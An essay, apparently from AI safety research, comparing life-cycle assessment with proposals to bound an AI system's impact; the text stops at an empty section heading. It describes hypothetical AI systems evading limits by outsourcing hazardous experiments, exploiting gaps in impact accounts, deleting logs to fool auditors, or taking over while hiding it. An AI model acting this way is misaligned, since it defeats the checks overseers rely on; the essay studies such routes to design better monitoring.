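# Using life-cycle accounting to define and limit an AI system's footprint

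## Two fields that try to bound the effects of a system

Life-cycle assessment (LCA) adds up the environmental effects of a product or service, from the extraction of raw materials to disposal. Companies and regulators use it to estimate, for example, the total environmental damage caused by a laptop, including damage from mining and manufacturing. Research on low-impact AI concerns the side effects of an AI system's actions. A system that can spend money or run laboratory equipment may change a good deal else while completing its task. Researchers look for ways to keep those other changes small, or to keep them inside a designated domain, meaning the part of the world in which people permit the system to have effects.

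Both fields deal with a system's footprint, which here means all of its effects, while "environmental footprint" covers only energy, materials and emissions. LCA practitioners have spent decades working out which effects to count, which to leave out and how to divide those that several products share. Their rules for counting a product's effects might help to specify where an AI system's effects must stop. No published work appears to join the two fields on this point, and there is no reason to expect every rule to carry over.

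### Confining what an AI system does

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea of confinement one of its early names, "domesticity". He classes it as motivation selection, which shapes a very intelligent machine's goals, rather than capability control, which limits what the machine is able to do. The reasoning, as John Danaher quotes it in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014), is that it is hard to specify how such a machine should behave in the world at large, because the specification would have to settle every trade-off in every situation. Specifying its behavior in one particular situation may be manageable, so designers could give the machine the goal of keeping its actions small and working "within a narrow context, and through a limited set of action modes". The usual example is an oracle, a system that only answers questions. *Superintelligence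 14*, a reading guide to the same part of the book, explains that a machine needs simpler rules if it deals with a simpler world.

A narrow goal does not guarantee narrow effects. Danaher points out that an oracle with the harmless-sounding goal of giving correct answers might acquire vast resources to make sure they are correct. A commenter on the reading guide argued that even an AI whose goal is to have exactly ten paperclips could end up filling the universe with computing equipment. The guide lists as an open research question how to give an AI a goal about a small part of the world without also giving it a reason to interfere with the rest for that part's sake. Danaher's basic worry about domesticity is that the machine's understanding of a small area of impact has to match ours, which means someone has to define "small" and "area".

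Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia entry on the problem, describes the goal as an agent that does its task with a minimum footprint. In the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep pouring water into a cauldron that is already full. A low-impact agent would fill the cauldron and do little else. If told to paint all cars pink, it would not release self-replicating machines that went on replicating after the last car. The idea appeals to designers because "have fewer side effects" might have a simpler core than a list of everything worth protecting, and they might not need to write that list. The list would be long, would depend on human values at every point, and would fail once the AI gained the power to affect something left out.

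If it does, nobody had found a compact statement of it when Arbital described the problem. The first difficulty is deciding which effects to count. Twitching a thumb moves atoms, and the resulting gravitational ripples eventually exert tiny forces on atoms across the galaxy. If every influence counts equally, all actions have the same maximal footprint, and an instruction to minimise it doesn't change what the agent does. One line of work tries to avoid this problem by measuring the size of changes and adding an impact penalty to the agent's objective, which lowers its score for changing the world relative to a baseline.

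*Bounded AI might be viable* (Mateusz, March 2025), written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, focuses on where an AI's effects happen. It describes a kind of AI that is allowed to have large effects, as long as they stay within a chosen domain of application and obey constraints that prevent large damage inside it. Two distinctions, between effects inside and outside the domain and between bounding effects and interrupting them, give a table of four questions.

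| | Bounds | Interruptibility |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the domain** | What limits the system's effects here? | How readily can people stop its effects here? |
| **Outside the domain** | What limits the system's effects here? | How readily can people stop its effects here? |

Each AI system gets what Mateusz calls a "spec", which has one value, not necessarily a single number, for each cell. A system qualifies as Bounded AI if its four values are enough to infer that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage. The columns depend on each other, because people need stronger assurance that they can interrupt a system when its possible effects are larger or less certain. The bottom row has to be stricter than the top one, since people usually have less control over the outside world than over the domain. Either a boundary or the lack of any channel between the two must therefore prevent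 effects in the domain from spreading outward. The builders have to create this separation where it does not already exist.

One of the post's examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for drug candidates and tests them in glassware or on organoids, small lab-grown models of organs. Inside its domain, the system might start a reaction that wrecks equipment, so a trustworthy person or a non-AI program checks each experiment before it runs. To protect everything outside the domain, the designers don't give the system skill at persuasion or the kind of computer engineering that would let it copy itself elsewhere.

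Two conditions in the proposal matter for counting effects. First, the values belong to the joint system, which consists of the model, the software around it, any filters on its output and any human oversight. A model can gain abilities from that software and lose others under monitoring, and the whole system acts on the world. Second, the builders have to know the domain well. For this reason, Mateusz rules out automating AI safety research as a whole but allows that some of its subtasks might qualify.

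Much of the proposal concerns limits on capabilities, but the post concedes that these are hard to draw in what it calls high-risk domains, such as medical research, where beneficial abilities are hard to separate from harmful ones. In these domains, the proposal has to rely more on limits on effects. Yet the four cells contain questions, and the post lacks the procedures LCA has for measuring an effect and adding up many small ones.

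### Adding up a product's effects

The international standards ISO 14040 and 14044 govern LCA. *Between Green Hills and Green Bills* (2024), a study of energy planning in Switzerland, sets out its four phases:

1. **Goal and scope.** The analysts state the purpose of the study and draw the system boundary, the line between the processes they include and those they leave out.
2. **Life-cycle inventory.** They list what each process takes in and gives off.
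3. **Impact assessment.** They convert the inventory into categories of harm, such as climate change or water use.
4. **Interpretation.** They work out which conclusions the numbers can support.

The inventory is the central part of a life-cycle assessment. In *All LCA models are wrong. Are some of them useful?*, Corlay, Pelcat and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of flow in it. Goods and energy that pass from one industrial process to another mostly serve to connect the processes. The analyst ultimately wants the flows from and to nature, such as ore taken out of the ground and carbon dioxide released into the air. The impact assessment then sorts these into categories. Version 3.1 of the European Environmental Footprint method has sixteen.

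Analysts track many categories of impact across the whole life cycle because reducing one impact can increase another. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026), which applies LCA to the generative AI model Moshi, calls the method essential for diagnosing shifts between life-cycle phases or kinds of impact. A new chip, for example, might use less electricity but take more water to make. Similarly, an AI system with a limit on one measured effect could shift its impact to an effect that nobody measures, which is a reason for its specification to cover a long list of effects too.

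The goal-and-scope phase also sets the functional unit, the amount of service against which all effects are measured. For a chatbot, it could be one answered query. Comparisons can mislead without a functional unit, because a data centre that emits twice as much as its neighbour may have answered ten times as many queries. A good functional unit also includes a standard of performance, since a wrong answer is not equivalent to a right one. For the laboratory assistant, the unit might be one drug candidate tested to an agreed standard. However, a limit per unit does not cap the total, because the number of units can grow.

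Analysts follow effects along a supply chain using input-output tables, which they borrow from economics. Wassily Leontief proposed the first such tables of the United States, for 1919 and 1929, according to *Upstreamness and downstreamness in input-output analysis from local and aggregate information* (2020). The first environmental versions followed in the late 1960s, according to *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024). Analysts use the tables to calculate how much each sector must produce to meet a given demand. Sectors must produce more than customers ask for because they use up some of each other's output in production.

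As an example with invented numbers, suppose an economy has two sectors, electricity and computing, and a customer buys $96 worth of computing, enough to answer one million queries. The two sectors need the following inputs from each other.

| Input | For each $1 of electricity | For each $1 of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | $0 | $0.40 |
| Computing | $0.10 | $0 |

The numbers in this table form the matrix A. Its entry in row i and column j is the value of input from sector i that one dollar of output from sector j requires. The vector f is final demand, what customers buy from each sector: here $0 of electricity and $96 of computing. The vector x is total output, everything that each sector has to produce. *Reconstruction of Demand Shocks in Input-Output Networks* (2020) starts from the observation that a sector's output goes either to other sectors or to final customers, so that

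x = Ax + f.

Moving Ax to the left gives (I − A)x = f, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which plays the part of the number 1. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of (I − A), the matrix counterpart of dividing by it, gives

x = (I − A)⁻¹f.

Economists call (I − A)⁻¹ the Leontief inverse. In the example, the solution is $40 of electricity and $100 of computing. Producing the $100 of computing takes $40 of electricity, producing that electricity takes $4 of computing, and the remaining $96 of computing goes to the customer.

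Calculating environmental effects requires one more vector, b, which lists each sector's direct effect per dollar of output. Suppose it is 2 kg of carbon dioxide for electricity and 0.1 kg for computing. The total effect is b·x, each sector's output times its direct effect, summed over the sectors: 2 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 90 kg per million queries. The computing company's own emissions for the order are only 9.6 kg, roughly a tenth of the total. Adding the electricity it buys for the order brings the figure to 86.4 kg. The inverse also captures the last 3.6 kg by summing an endless loop in which power companies buy computing, which needs electricity, which needs more computing.

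Practitioners of LCA often do the same sort of calculation with individual processes in place of whole sectors. *Between Green Hills and Green Bills* uses a matrix for its inventory because feedback loops then fit in without trouble. (The letter A can stand for a differently built matrix in that setting.)

For an AI system, the calculation provides a definite rule for following an effect from one actor to the next, which discussions of minimum footprints lack. If the laboratory assistant orders a solvent, the rule determines how much of the emissions from the solvent factory and its suppliers to attribute to the assistant. But the equation assumes fixed recipes, in which doubling the output always requires doubling the inputs. An AI that finds a new way to reach its goal, or persuades a supplier to work differently, changes A itself. The vector b also includes only effects that somebody has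 quantified. The method therefore suits an agent's purchases much better than its inventions or its influence on people.

The standard uses of LCA share this limit. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* divides AI's effects into first-order effects directly from developing and running it, second-order effects from industries changing as they use it, and third-order effects on ways of life and the structure of the economy. Corlay and colleagues describe LCA as a method for direct impacts and say that indirect and systemic ones remain difficult to quantify robustly. The concerns raised by Bostrom and on Arbital are mostly about these indirect and systemic effects.

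Material flow analysis (MFA), a related method, tracks the materials that enter, leave and accumulate in a defined system such as a city or a factory. Because matter is conserved, inputs must equal outputs plus accumulation. This adds a check on the accounts, since any mismatch means a flow is missing.

### Accounts and specifications

An account describes a system's effects, while a specification limits them by stating which effects the system may have and where, precisely enough for someone to check. The figure of 90 kg per million queries is an account, and its quality as an account doesn't depend on how large the number is. "At most 50 kg per million queries" is a simple specification. The computing company in the example meets it if the analyst counts only the company's own emissions, but fails if the analyst includes the supply chain. A limit therefore needs a rule for what to count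 as well as a number.

Environmental regulators already use both accounts and specifications. Corlay and colleagues observe that regulators need estimates of environmental impact to enforce quotas, calculate taxes and tell a company where to stop. They expect the European Commission to make producers of information technology publish LCA-based footprints, which are accounts, and to set minimum environmental criteria for their products, which are specifications. However, they doubt that practitioners have mastered the underlying models. They cite a review of more than 100 publications on the energy use of data centres, which found that the estimates rest almost entirely on models and differ widely between studies. A limit based on such estimates would therefore also vary with the study used.

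Some of the trouble has the same cause as in Arbital's twitching thumb example. A complete inventory for an electronic device would include a share of the machines that made it, a share of the machines that made those machines, and so on without end. LCA practitioners therefore draw a boundary and adopt cutoff criteria for flows they expect to be negligible. They accept that the count is incomplete and record where it stops.

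AI safety research divides the work in a similar way. Mateusz lists Guaranteed Safe AI, a family of approaches, as related to Bounded AI. It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world, with a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A third component, the verifier, provides a proof that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The world model serves as the account, and the proof covers only the effects that the model includes, a limitation any LCA practitioner would recognise.

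AI developers already publish guidance on side effects, in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user asks it to clean up a desktop, and it tells models to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes models filling in the details of a task "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". OpenAI has since rewritten the document, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) lists harm minimization as one of five underlying values. A developer can train a model on guidance like this. But a specification in the stricter sense needs a quantity that an auditor could compare with a record of what the model did, and "extra care" doesn't provide one.

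A capable AI working under a limit may look for gaps in the inventory, which a laptop does not do, and it may search far more thoroughly than the laptop's manufacturer might. Better arithmetic will not fix this flaw in the comparison with products. Arbital warns that the more an imperfect measure of impact would hamper an AI, the more the AI stands to gain from finding a loophole in it. If the account for the laboratory assistant covers only work done inside the laboratory, the assistant can meet a strict limit on hazardous experiments by paying an outside contractor to run them.

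## Drawing the boundary and detecting what crosses it

An AI assistant can get around its limit by hiring a contractor if the boundary is drawn at the laboratory door. Under the ISO standards for life-cycle assessment (LCA), analysts should place the system boundary where only elementary flows cross it. *Materials and energy flows in industry and ecosystem networks* (Suh, 2004) quotes the definition of these flows, which covers materials and energy taken from the environment with no earlier human transformation, and those released into it with no later one. Crude oil in the ground and carbon dioxide leaving a chimney are both elementary flows. A bottle of solvent isn't, because a factory made it, so if one crosses the boundary, the analyst has to move the boundary outward until the factory is inside.

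### Following the supply chain back to nature

The solvent factory buys electricity and steel vessels, which are not elementary flows either, so the boundary has to move again. It could stop only at a closed cluster, a group of producers that buy from nothing but nature and one another. Suh thinks it would be hard to prove or disprove that such clusters exist, and fair to assume that every process in a modern economy connects to every other, directly or indirectly. Read literally, the rule therefore puts the entire, often global, supply chain inside the boundary. A diagram that adds suppliers one at a time cannot cover that whole chain, but the Leontief inverse can, at least within the economy its table covers, because it sums the endless loops. In practice, most studies stop much earlier because the ISO standards also allow cutoffs.

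The designers of an AI system have to draw its designated domain and its system boundary separately. They want the domain to be small, but the boundary has to be large enough to include whatever the system causes elsewhere. The laboratory assistant could have a domain of one building and a system boundary that includes every supplier and contractor it pays. If the designers use the same line for both, the account will leave out any effect outside the domain, and nobody will see that the assistant has broken its limit.

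Even with a very wide boundary, what counts toward a product's footprint sometimes depends on convention. Suh reports a study of the emissions behind a passenger car in which an input-output calculation gave about forty times as much ammonia as a process-by-process calculation. Ammonia comes mostly from farming, and almost all of the difference came from food that people ate in company lunchrooms and at business meals along the supply chain. German law requires larger companies to have lunchrooms, so statisticians record the food eaten there as an input to industry. They count food that employees bring from home as private consumption, so the car's total excludes the ammonia from producing it.

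The same amount of ammonia enters the air either way, and both calculations are arithmetically correct. An AI specification could depend on an equally obscure convention. Suppose the laboratory assistant has a limit on its effects on people outside the building, and a technician reads its advice at work and acts on it at home. Someone has to decide whether that counts as an effect of the assistant or a private choice of the technician. If nobody decides before setting the limit, the same behavior could pass with one auditor and fail with another.

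Analysts can also leave things out without fully intending to. According to Suh, most process-by-process inventories omit overheads such as head offices, marketing and company cars, and generally neglect capital goods, meaning buildings and machinery. The omission can be significant for service industries, which own little else.

### Boundaries for an AI system's environmental footprint

Researchers who measure the energy and material use of AI have not agreed on a boundary. *From Cradle to Cloud* (2026) reviews 61 studies published between 2019 and 2025 and sorts them by which stages of an AI system's life they cover. Many studies cover more than one stage.

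| Stage | Studies that cover it |
|---|---|
| Hardware manufacturing | 20 |
| Infrastructure construction | 25 |
| Dataset creation and preprocessing | 5 |
| Experimentation and research | 8 |
| Training | 31 |
| Adaptation after training | 0 |
| Deployment and inference (answering queries) | 36 |
| Disposal of hardware | 8 |

Some of these studies use "life cycle" to mean only training and inference. The count of 25 for infrastructure is generous, because most of those papers only multiply the computers' electricity use by a factor for cooling and other overheads, and leave out the concrete and steel. A more serious gap is that none of the studies covers adapting a finished model to a particular task. This often takes little energy compared with the original training, but thousands of organisations may adapt the same model, and the review warns that together they could use as much energy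 as the original training or more. Only eight studies treat experiments as a separate stage, although the review cites an outside analysis suggesting that most of OpenAI's computing went to experiments rather than to training or inference.

*Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* (Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, Amazon, July 2026) estimates how much each choice matters. It describes the boundary of a training run along four dimensions.

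**Activity** is the range of development work included in the footprint. The final training run produced 37% of the project's emissions for the language model BLOOM and about half for OLMo, another language model. It produced only 4% for the speech model Moshi, which a new laboratory built from scratch, because novel designs need more failed attempts.

The **power** boundary sets which equipment's electricity use counts. Developers usually publish the electricity that chips draw while actively computing, which was 54.5% of the total for BLOOM. Idle servers used another 32%, and shared infrastructure used the remaining 13.5%.

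Life-cycle accounting includes emissions from manufacturing the hardware. Counting them adds 20–30% to emissions by one estimate, and they make up about 14.5% of the total by another.

**Geography** determines the carbon intensity of the electricity. Training BLOOM on a French grid that emitted 57 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour produced 25 tonnes of emissions, while training OpenAI's GPT-3 on a grid at 429 grams produced 502 tonnes. GPT-3's emissions were about twenty times as high, although these figures imply that it used less than three times as much electricity. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of geography strictly belongs to the impact assessment and not to the boundary, but they include it because it changes the result so much.

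The effects of narrow boundary choices compound. Suppose a project's final run takes 37% of its electricity, and active chips take 54.5% of the run's electricity. A developer who reports only the active chips in the final run then reports about a fifth of the project's electricity. If the final run's share were 4%, as it was for Moshi, the developer would report only about 2%. Estimates of the water that language models use vary even more. Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that these estimates differ by orders of magnitude, partly because some include the water used off site to generate a data centre's electricity and others don't.

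Makers of physical products use product category rules, which set one boundary for all products of a type, such as refrigerators, so that buyers can compare their environmental declarations. No such rule exists for training an AI model, and Bashir and colleagues think a full one would be premature. They propose that developers start by reporting what they can already measure, then extend their records to experiments and suppliers. They would leave questions that private data can't settle, such as how to divide a model's training emissions among its later users, to collective agreement.

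General guidance from the European standards body ETSI, *Guidelines for Assessing the Environmental Impact of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2026), reached its final draft in April. An identical text, *Guidelines for assessing the environmental impact of artificial intelligence systems* (2026), is already in force at ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. ETSI ties the boundary to the functional unit. In one of its examples, a refrigerator has a basic mode and an enhanced mode in which AI adjusts the cooling to the contents. The analyst should leave the AI out if the functional unit is 200 litres of cooling space for ten years in basic mode, but must include it if the unit is the same space in enhanced mode. If the unit doesn't mention a mode, the analyst should include the AI according to how people typically use the refrigerator.

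The rule makes sense for comparing refrigerators but would be dangerous in an AI safety specification. The basic-mode study leaves the AI out of the account even though it is still in the refrigerator. Similarly, a safety specification that counted only what the laboratory assistant needs to test drug candidates would omit the abilities and connections that the task doesn't require, which are the ones that worry people who want to confine the assistant.

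ETSI also defines when an AI system that its developers keep updating becomes a new one, which Bashir and colleagues leave open. Updates and retraining belong to the same life cycle as long as they don't change the developers' original requirements. If the requirements change, it becomes a different system, which might need its own functional unit. A safety specification could borrow this rule almost unchanged, because checking a limit on a drug-testing assistant gives auditors little evidence about the same model once its owners use it to negotiate contracts.

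ETSI's main account does not cover the AI's effects on what users do. For these, ETSI tells analysts to draw a consequence tree, which branches from the use of the AI to whatever changes because of it, and to assess the greenhouse gas emissions of each branch. In its worked example, programmers write code with AI. The tree starts with the programmers' share of the AI's own footprint, then covers fewer or different questions on internet forums, new ways of testing code, and products the company could not have offered before. One of the last branches is labelled "Etc." because what follows depends on the industry. ETSI warns that an assessment covering several AI agents may become very complex.

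### Mass balance

Whatever the boundary, some flows across it may go unrecorded. MFA can reveal them by checking, for any given period, that

inputs = outputs + change in stock.

Suppose the laboratory receives 200 kg of solvent in one month. Its waste company collects 150 kg, 10 kg leaves in samples, and the stock in the storeroom grows by 20 kg, from 60 kg to 80 kg. This accounts for 150 + 10 + 20 = 180 kg. Nobody recorded where the other 20 kg went. It may have gone up the fume hood, down the drain or out of the door in somebody's bag.

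The gap shows how much is missing but not where it went, and it is only meaningful if it exceeds the measurement error. If the scales are accurate to within 2%, the errors on the deliveries, the waste, the samples and the two stock counts can add up to 10 kg at most, so measurement error alone cannot explain a gap of 20 kg. A theft of 5 kg a month could go undetected because it is smaller than the possible error. Replacing 20 kg of solvent with 20 kg of water could also go undetected, because the total mass would still balance. To detect that substitution, the laboratory would need a separate mass balance for each substance.

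Majeau-Bettez, Pauliuk and colleagues (2016), in *Balance issues in input–output analysis*, discuss inventories that record every flow in several units, such as mass, carbon content and price. They also show that a gap doesn't always indicate a missing flow. In their invented economy, a single category called agricultural products is sold to several buyers. The products that energy companies buy contain 0.75 kg of carbon per kilogram, and those that final customers buy contain 0.26 kg, as might happen if the category combined biofuel and food. The original records balance in both mass and carbon. But when the analysts use the average carbon content to calculate the flows for a new set of customer orders, the masses still balance while 0.9 kg of carbon appears without a source. No flow is missing, and the gap arises because the category is too broad. In other cases, an overly broad category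 distorts the result without upsetting any balance. Majeau-Bettez and colleagues conclude that imbalances are neither necessary nor sufficient for a systematic error in a footprint.

A balance is still far better than no check. The Toxics Release Inventory, in which American companies report their releases of hazardous chemicals, has no such check built in, and it omits companies below its reporting threshold. Suh cites an estimate that oil and gas extraction sites alone released 1,700 times as much barium as the entire inventory recorded for 1988.

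### Leakage between countries

A country's material accounts can balance perfectly and still omit most of what its consumption causes. Many governments track domestic material consumption, which is what the country extracts plus what it imports, minus what it exports. The UN Statistics Division's *Responsible consumption and production* puts the world total at 92.1 billion tons in 2015 and 115.1 billion in 2022. The omission arises because the measure counts imports at their weight when they cross the border.

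If making one ton of copper takes 100 tons of ore, a country that mines the ore itself adds 100 tons to its domestic material consumption. If it closes the mine and imports the finished metal, it adds only one ton. The same 100 tons are still mined, but 99 of them now appear in the exporter's account. This is leakage, an effect that moves outside the boundary and so disappears from the account. Schaffartzik, Eisenmenger and colleagues (2013), in *Consumption‐based Material Flow Accounting*, note that most standard national inventories have this flaw, for energy and emissions as well as for materials.

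The material footprint corrects this by assigning all extraction, wherever it happens, to the country whose final customers it serves. In the copper example, the footprint is 100 tons with or without the mine. Wiedmann and colleagues defined the measure in *The material footprint of nations* (2013) and calculated it for 186 countries. Official figures had suggested that some rich countries' economies were growing faster than their resource use, or even growing while resource use fell. Measured by the material footprint, the improvement was smaller than reported or did not exist. As countries got richer, they tended to extract a smaller share of their materials at home while consuming more overall. The paper found that a 10% rise in national income went with a 6% rise in the footprint.

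Later figures show the same pattern on a smaller scale. According to *Do material efficiency improvements backfire?*, Austria had a material footprint of 216 million tons in 2015 but extracted only 158 million tons at home. Its carbon footprint was 88 million tons, against 65 million emitted on its own territory. *Assessing the decoupling of economic growth from environmental impacts* found that between 2005 and 2014, the European Union's economic growth decoupled from environmental damage more strongly within its territory than in its consumption footprint. The consumption footprint also improved relative to growth, so leakage does not account for all of the territorial improvement.

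The choice of what to measure matters because an effect can shift from one unit to another, as well as from one country to another. Japan's government adopted four material flow indicators in 2006, and the total material entering the economy fell from 2.1 billion tons in 2000 to 1.5 billion in 2018. But *Supply Chain Factors Contributing to Improved Material Flow Indicators* identifies supply chain changes that improved those indicators while increasing the country's carbon footprint.

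The material footprint suggests a rule for the assistant and its contractor that counts every experiment run to fill the assistant's orders, whoever runs it and wherever. The rule closes that loophole but makes the count harder to measure. A material footprint can't be weighed at a border as imports can because, as *Resource productivity and environmental degradation in EU-27 countries* explains, it doesn't record the physical movement of resources. It connects the start of a production chain with its end, and analysts have to calculate that connection from a model of who buys what. For the assistant, they would need complete records of its orders. Even those records would miss an experiment that the assistant had persuaded a rival laboratory was worth doing anyway, because there would be no order to trace.

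### When every action affects everything

An AI system can have many effects that no invoice or weighing scale records, so its designers need another way to define a crossing. Counting everything outside the domain that differs because of the system's actions would not work. As Arbital's example of a twitching thumb shows, every action would get the same count, so an AI that preferred to flood the building would still prefer to do so.

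Arbital adds that this failure might not show up in testing. An AI with a crude picture of the world connects each action to only a few consequences, so the counts differ between actions and the limit seems to work. If the AI later learns enough physics to recognise that everything is connected, the limit stops having any effect. By then, the AI might be too intelligent for people to shut down.

LCA avoids the problem of the thumb by measuring amounts, in kilograms or joules, instead of counting things that change, so a disturbance far too small to measure adds practically nothing. But measuring amounts doesn't help in chaotic systems, where small disturbances grow into large ones. Arbital's example is the weather. If almost anything an AI does will have rearranged the whole atmosphere a year from now, the amount of air moved doesn't distinguish an AI that deliberately steers a hurricane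 into a city from one that makes a cup of tea.

### Dividing the world into cells

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) try to separate the hurricane from the tea by comparing probabilities. They suggest describing the world by millions or even billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They then use what they call coarse-graining, which puts two possible worlds in the same cell if all these variables have the same values, up to some rounding. Differences within a cell, such as an atom in the president's body being slightly to the left of where it would have been, don't count.

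The AI then predicts how likely each cell is if it is switched on, an event they call X, and how likely it is if it stays off, ¬X. Writing V for the list of values that defines a cell, their simplest measure of impact is

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|,

the largest difference in probability for any cell. Here is an example with invented numbers and a single variable, the electricity use of the county around the laboratory.

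| Electricity use | AI off | AI on, ordinary work | AI on, takes over the power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| High | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.95 |

R is 0.01 for ordinary work and 0.75 for the takeover. The variable has to be the county's electricity use because the AI's own use would immediately reveal whether the AI was on.

Because R depends on predictions, it sensibly leaves out chaotic effects that can't be foreseen. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, switches their vote and decides the result. Nobody could have foreseen this, so the AI's predictions are the same with and without the breakfast, and its impact counts as low. If the AI steers a hurricane on purpose, the effect is foreseeable, at least to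 the AI, and R is high. Arbital doubts that ignorance should excuse so much, and asks whether an AI could release poison as long as it didn't know who would be harmed. Part of the answer is that the AI may be able to predict how many people will die even if it can't predict who, but R captures this only if the number of deaths is among the variables.

The variables resemble LCA's impact categories, but analysts choose a category such as water use because it matters, while a variable such as the brightness of the South Pole can be useful even if nobody cares about it. Armstrong and Levinstein want the variables to be so many and so varied that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. The designers wouldn't have to measure them, since the AI makes its own estimates. If the AI has a designated domain, the designers could leave out the variables inside it. A sufficiently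 powerful AI could still take over the world and then hold every variable at its usual value. Armstrong and Levinstein accept this, and intend the method to stop an AI before it becomes that powerful.

The formula also has a problem that gets worse as designers add variables. Suppose there are twenty independent variables, each equally likely to be high or low. They define about a million cells, each with a probability of about one in a million. If the AI forces ten of the variables to be high, 1,024 cells remain possible, each with a probability of 1/1,024, so R is just under 0.001. That is a tenth of the score in the table for an AI doing ordinary work, even though this AI controls half the variables.

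Adding up the differences over all cells, and halving the total so that it runs from 0 to 1, gives 0.999 for the same AI, which is much more reasonable. But this version errs in the other direction, because with a billion such variables, changing each one's probability by a thousandth brings the sum to practically 1, and every action again has the maximum footprint. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum only as one example and say that "softer" versions might work. Anyone choosing a version has to decide how many small changes are worth one large one, and LCA analysts face the same question when they try to combine climate change and water use into a single score.

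### Looking for traces

Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals does not use the list of variables. They reason that if no record survives of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. An AI would have a low impact in the same sense if a future investigator could not tell whether it had ever been switched on.

The investigator has unlimited reasoning ability and access to all the facts about, for example, the world fifty years from now. This might be enough to detect any AI, however careful, so the test measures how hard the detection is. It reveals the facts in random order until they are expected to be ten times as probable under one hypothesis (on or off) as under the other. R is the fraction of all the facts revealed. If each fact is twice as probable with the AI on as with it off, four facts are enough. If each is only 1.001 times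 as probable, it takes about 2,300. An AI that is hard to detect therefore gets a high R, so a designer who wants to penalise impact has to reverse the scale, for instance by using 1 − R.

This test gives the right result for the thumb, because each of its effects is so faint that the investigator would need an enormous number of them. An AI that had reorganised the economy would leave evidence almost everywhere. But the test doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones, since curing a disease leaves many traces and quietly killing one hermit might leave very few.

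The ideal investigator is also hypothetical, so the AI has to estimate what one would conclude, and human auditors can check only the traces they find. If designers train an AI on what human auditors detect, they give it a reason to delete its logs. Deleting logs doesn't reduce the AI's effects, and an ideal investigator would presumably notice the deletion.

An AI that does nothing may still leave traces, because people will talk about the fact that it exists. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggest putting it in a sealed box so that nobody outside can see whether it is running. The box is meant to make the worlds with and without the AI more alike, so that any visible difference comes from the AI's decisions. This would be hard to apply to an AI laboratory assistant, because the people who work with it know it is running.

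### Looking for a substitute for mass balance

You can't tell from any of these measures whether something has been left out. If the designers forget a variable, R comes out lower and nothing looks wrong. The omission was visible in the solvent account because 20 kg failed to add up. An equivalent check for an AI would need a quantity that has to balance.

Influence is a poor candidate for life-cycle accounting because it isn't conserved. A laboratory that gives away a kilogram of solvent has one kilogram less, but an assistant that sends a persuasive message to a thousand people still has the message. The message's effect can be zero or far larger than anything that went into it. Influence also doesn't add up across systems. Arbital describes two AIs with the same task, each ready to take over all of the work if the other fails. Each calculates that the task would be done without it and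 concludes that it has almost no impact, so their estimates add up to almost nothing, even though together the AIs may change a great deal. Armstrong and Levinstein had noticed that many low-impact AIs might jointly have a large impact, and suggested making each AI indifferent to the existence and output of the others. They called this a patch for one problem, with no guarantee that there are no others.

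Leakage between countries is easier to deal with because world extraction is a fixed total in any given year. When exports and imports cancel out, countries' domestic material consumption and their material footprints each add up to that total, so tons missing from one country's account must be in another's. But if the assistant's account omits its influence on a supplier, that influence may not appear in any account.

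Probabilities do have to balance, since they must add up to 1. In the table above, ordinary work lowers the probability of low electricity use by 0.01 and raises that of high use by 0.01, so the changes cancel. This check can expose an arithmetic mistake but not an unrecorded effect, because the changes cancel whether or not the list of variables is complete. If an analyst left out the water supply, the probabilities for electricity would still add up to 1.

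Comparing the world with a forecast looks more promising. If the assistant's account predicts no change outside the laboratory and the neighbourhood's water use doubles, either the account is missing something or something else caused the increase. The difficulty is ruling out the second explanation. The storeroom manager knows from conservation of mass that the gap should be exactly zero, and the quality of the scales determines how far the measured gap may differ from that. No law fixes what a neighbourhood's water use should have been, and ordinary forecasting errors could easily hide an effect much larger than 2%.

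Designers can balance the things that carry influence. The assistant needs materials, electricity and money to do most things, and it needs a network connection to send messages. Money can be balanced nearly as well as mass. Majeau-Bettez and colleagues treat the two alike, provided that no banks are inside the boundary, since banks can create money. If the assistant's payments plus the change in its account balance don't equal its income, it has made a payment that nobody recorded. Designers can check messages by comparing two independent counts, one from the assistant's software and the other from the equipment that connects the building to the internet.

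Electricity records could in principle reveal unlogged computing, because every calculation uses power. BLOOM's figures suggest that the margin of error would be wide. Idle servers and shared infrastructure took 45.5% of its electricity, so an auditor who knew only the total and the list of jobs would have to account for almost half of the consumption before concluding that any computing was unlogged. Metering the chips separately would reduce the unexplained share.

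These checks work best where there are few places to cross. A laboratory with one loading bay, one bank account and one network connection is much easier to balance than one where the assistant can reach the outside through every employee's telephone. But the checks don't assess the content of a message. A 2,000-byte email balances whether it orders gloves or persuades a supplier to do something reckless. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure has the same limit, because it exempts the AI's output message so that the AI can be of some use. The measure still discourages the AI from acting by other routes, but the message can be as dangerous as it would be without the measure.

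## Leaving out small effects: cutoff rules and truncation error

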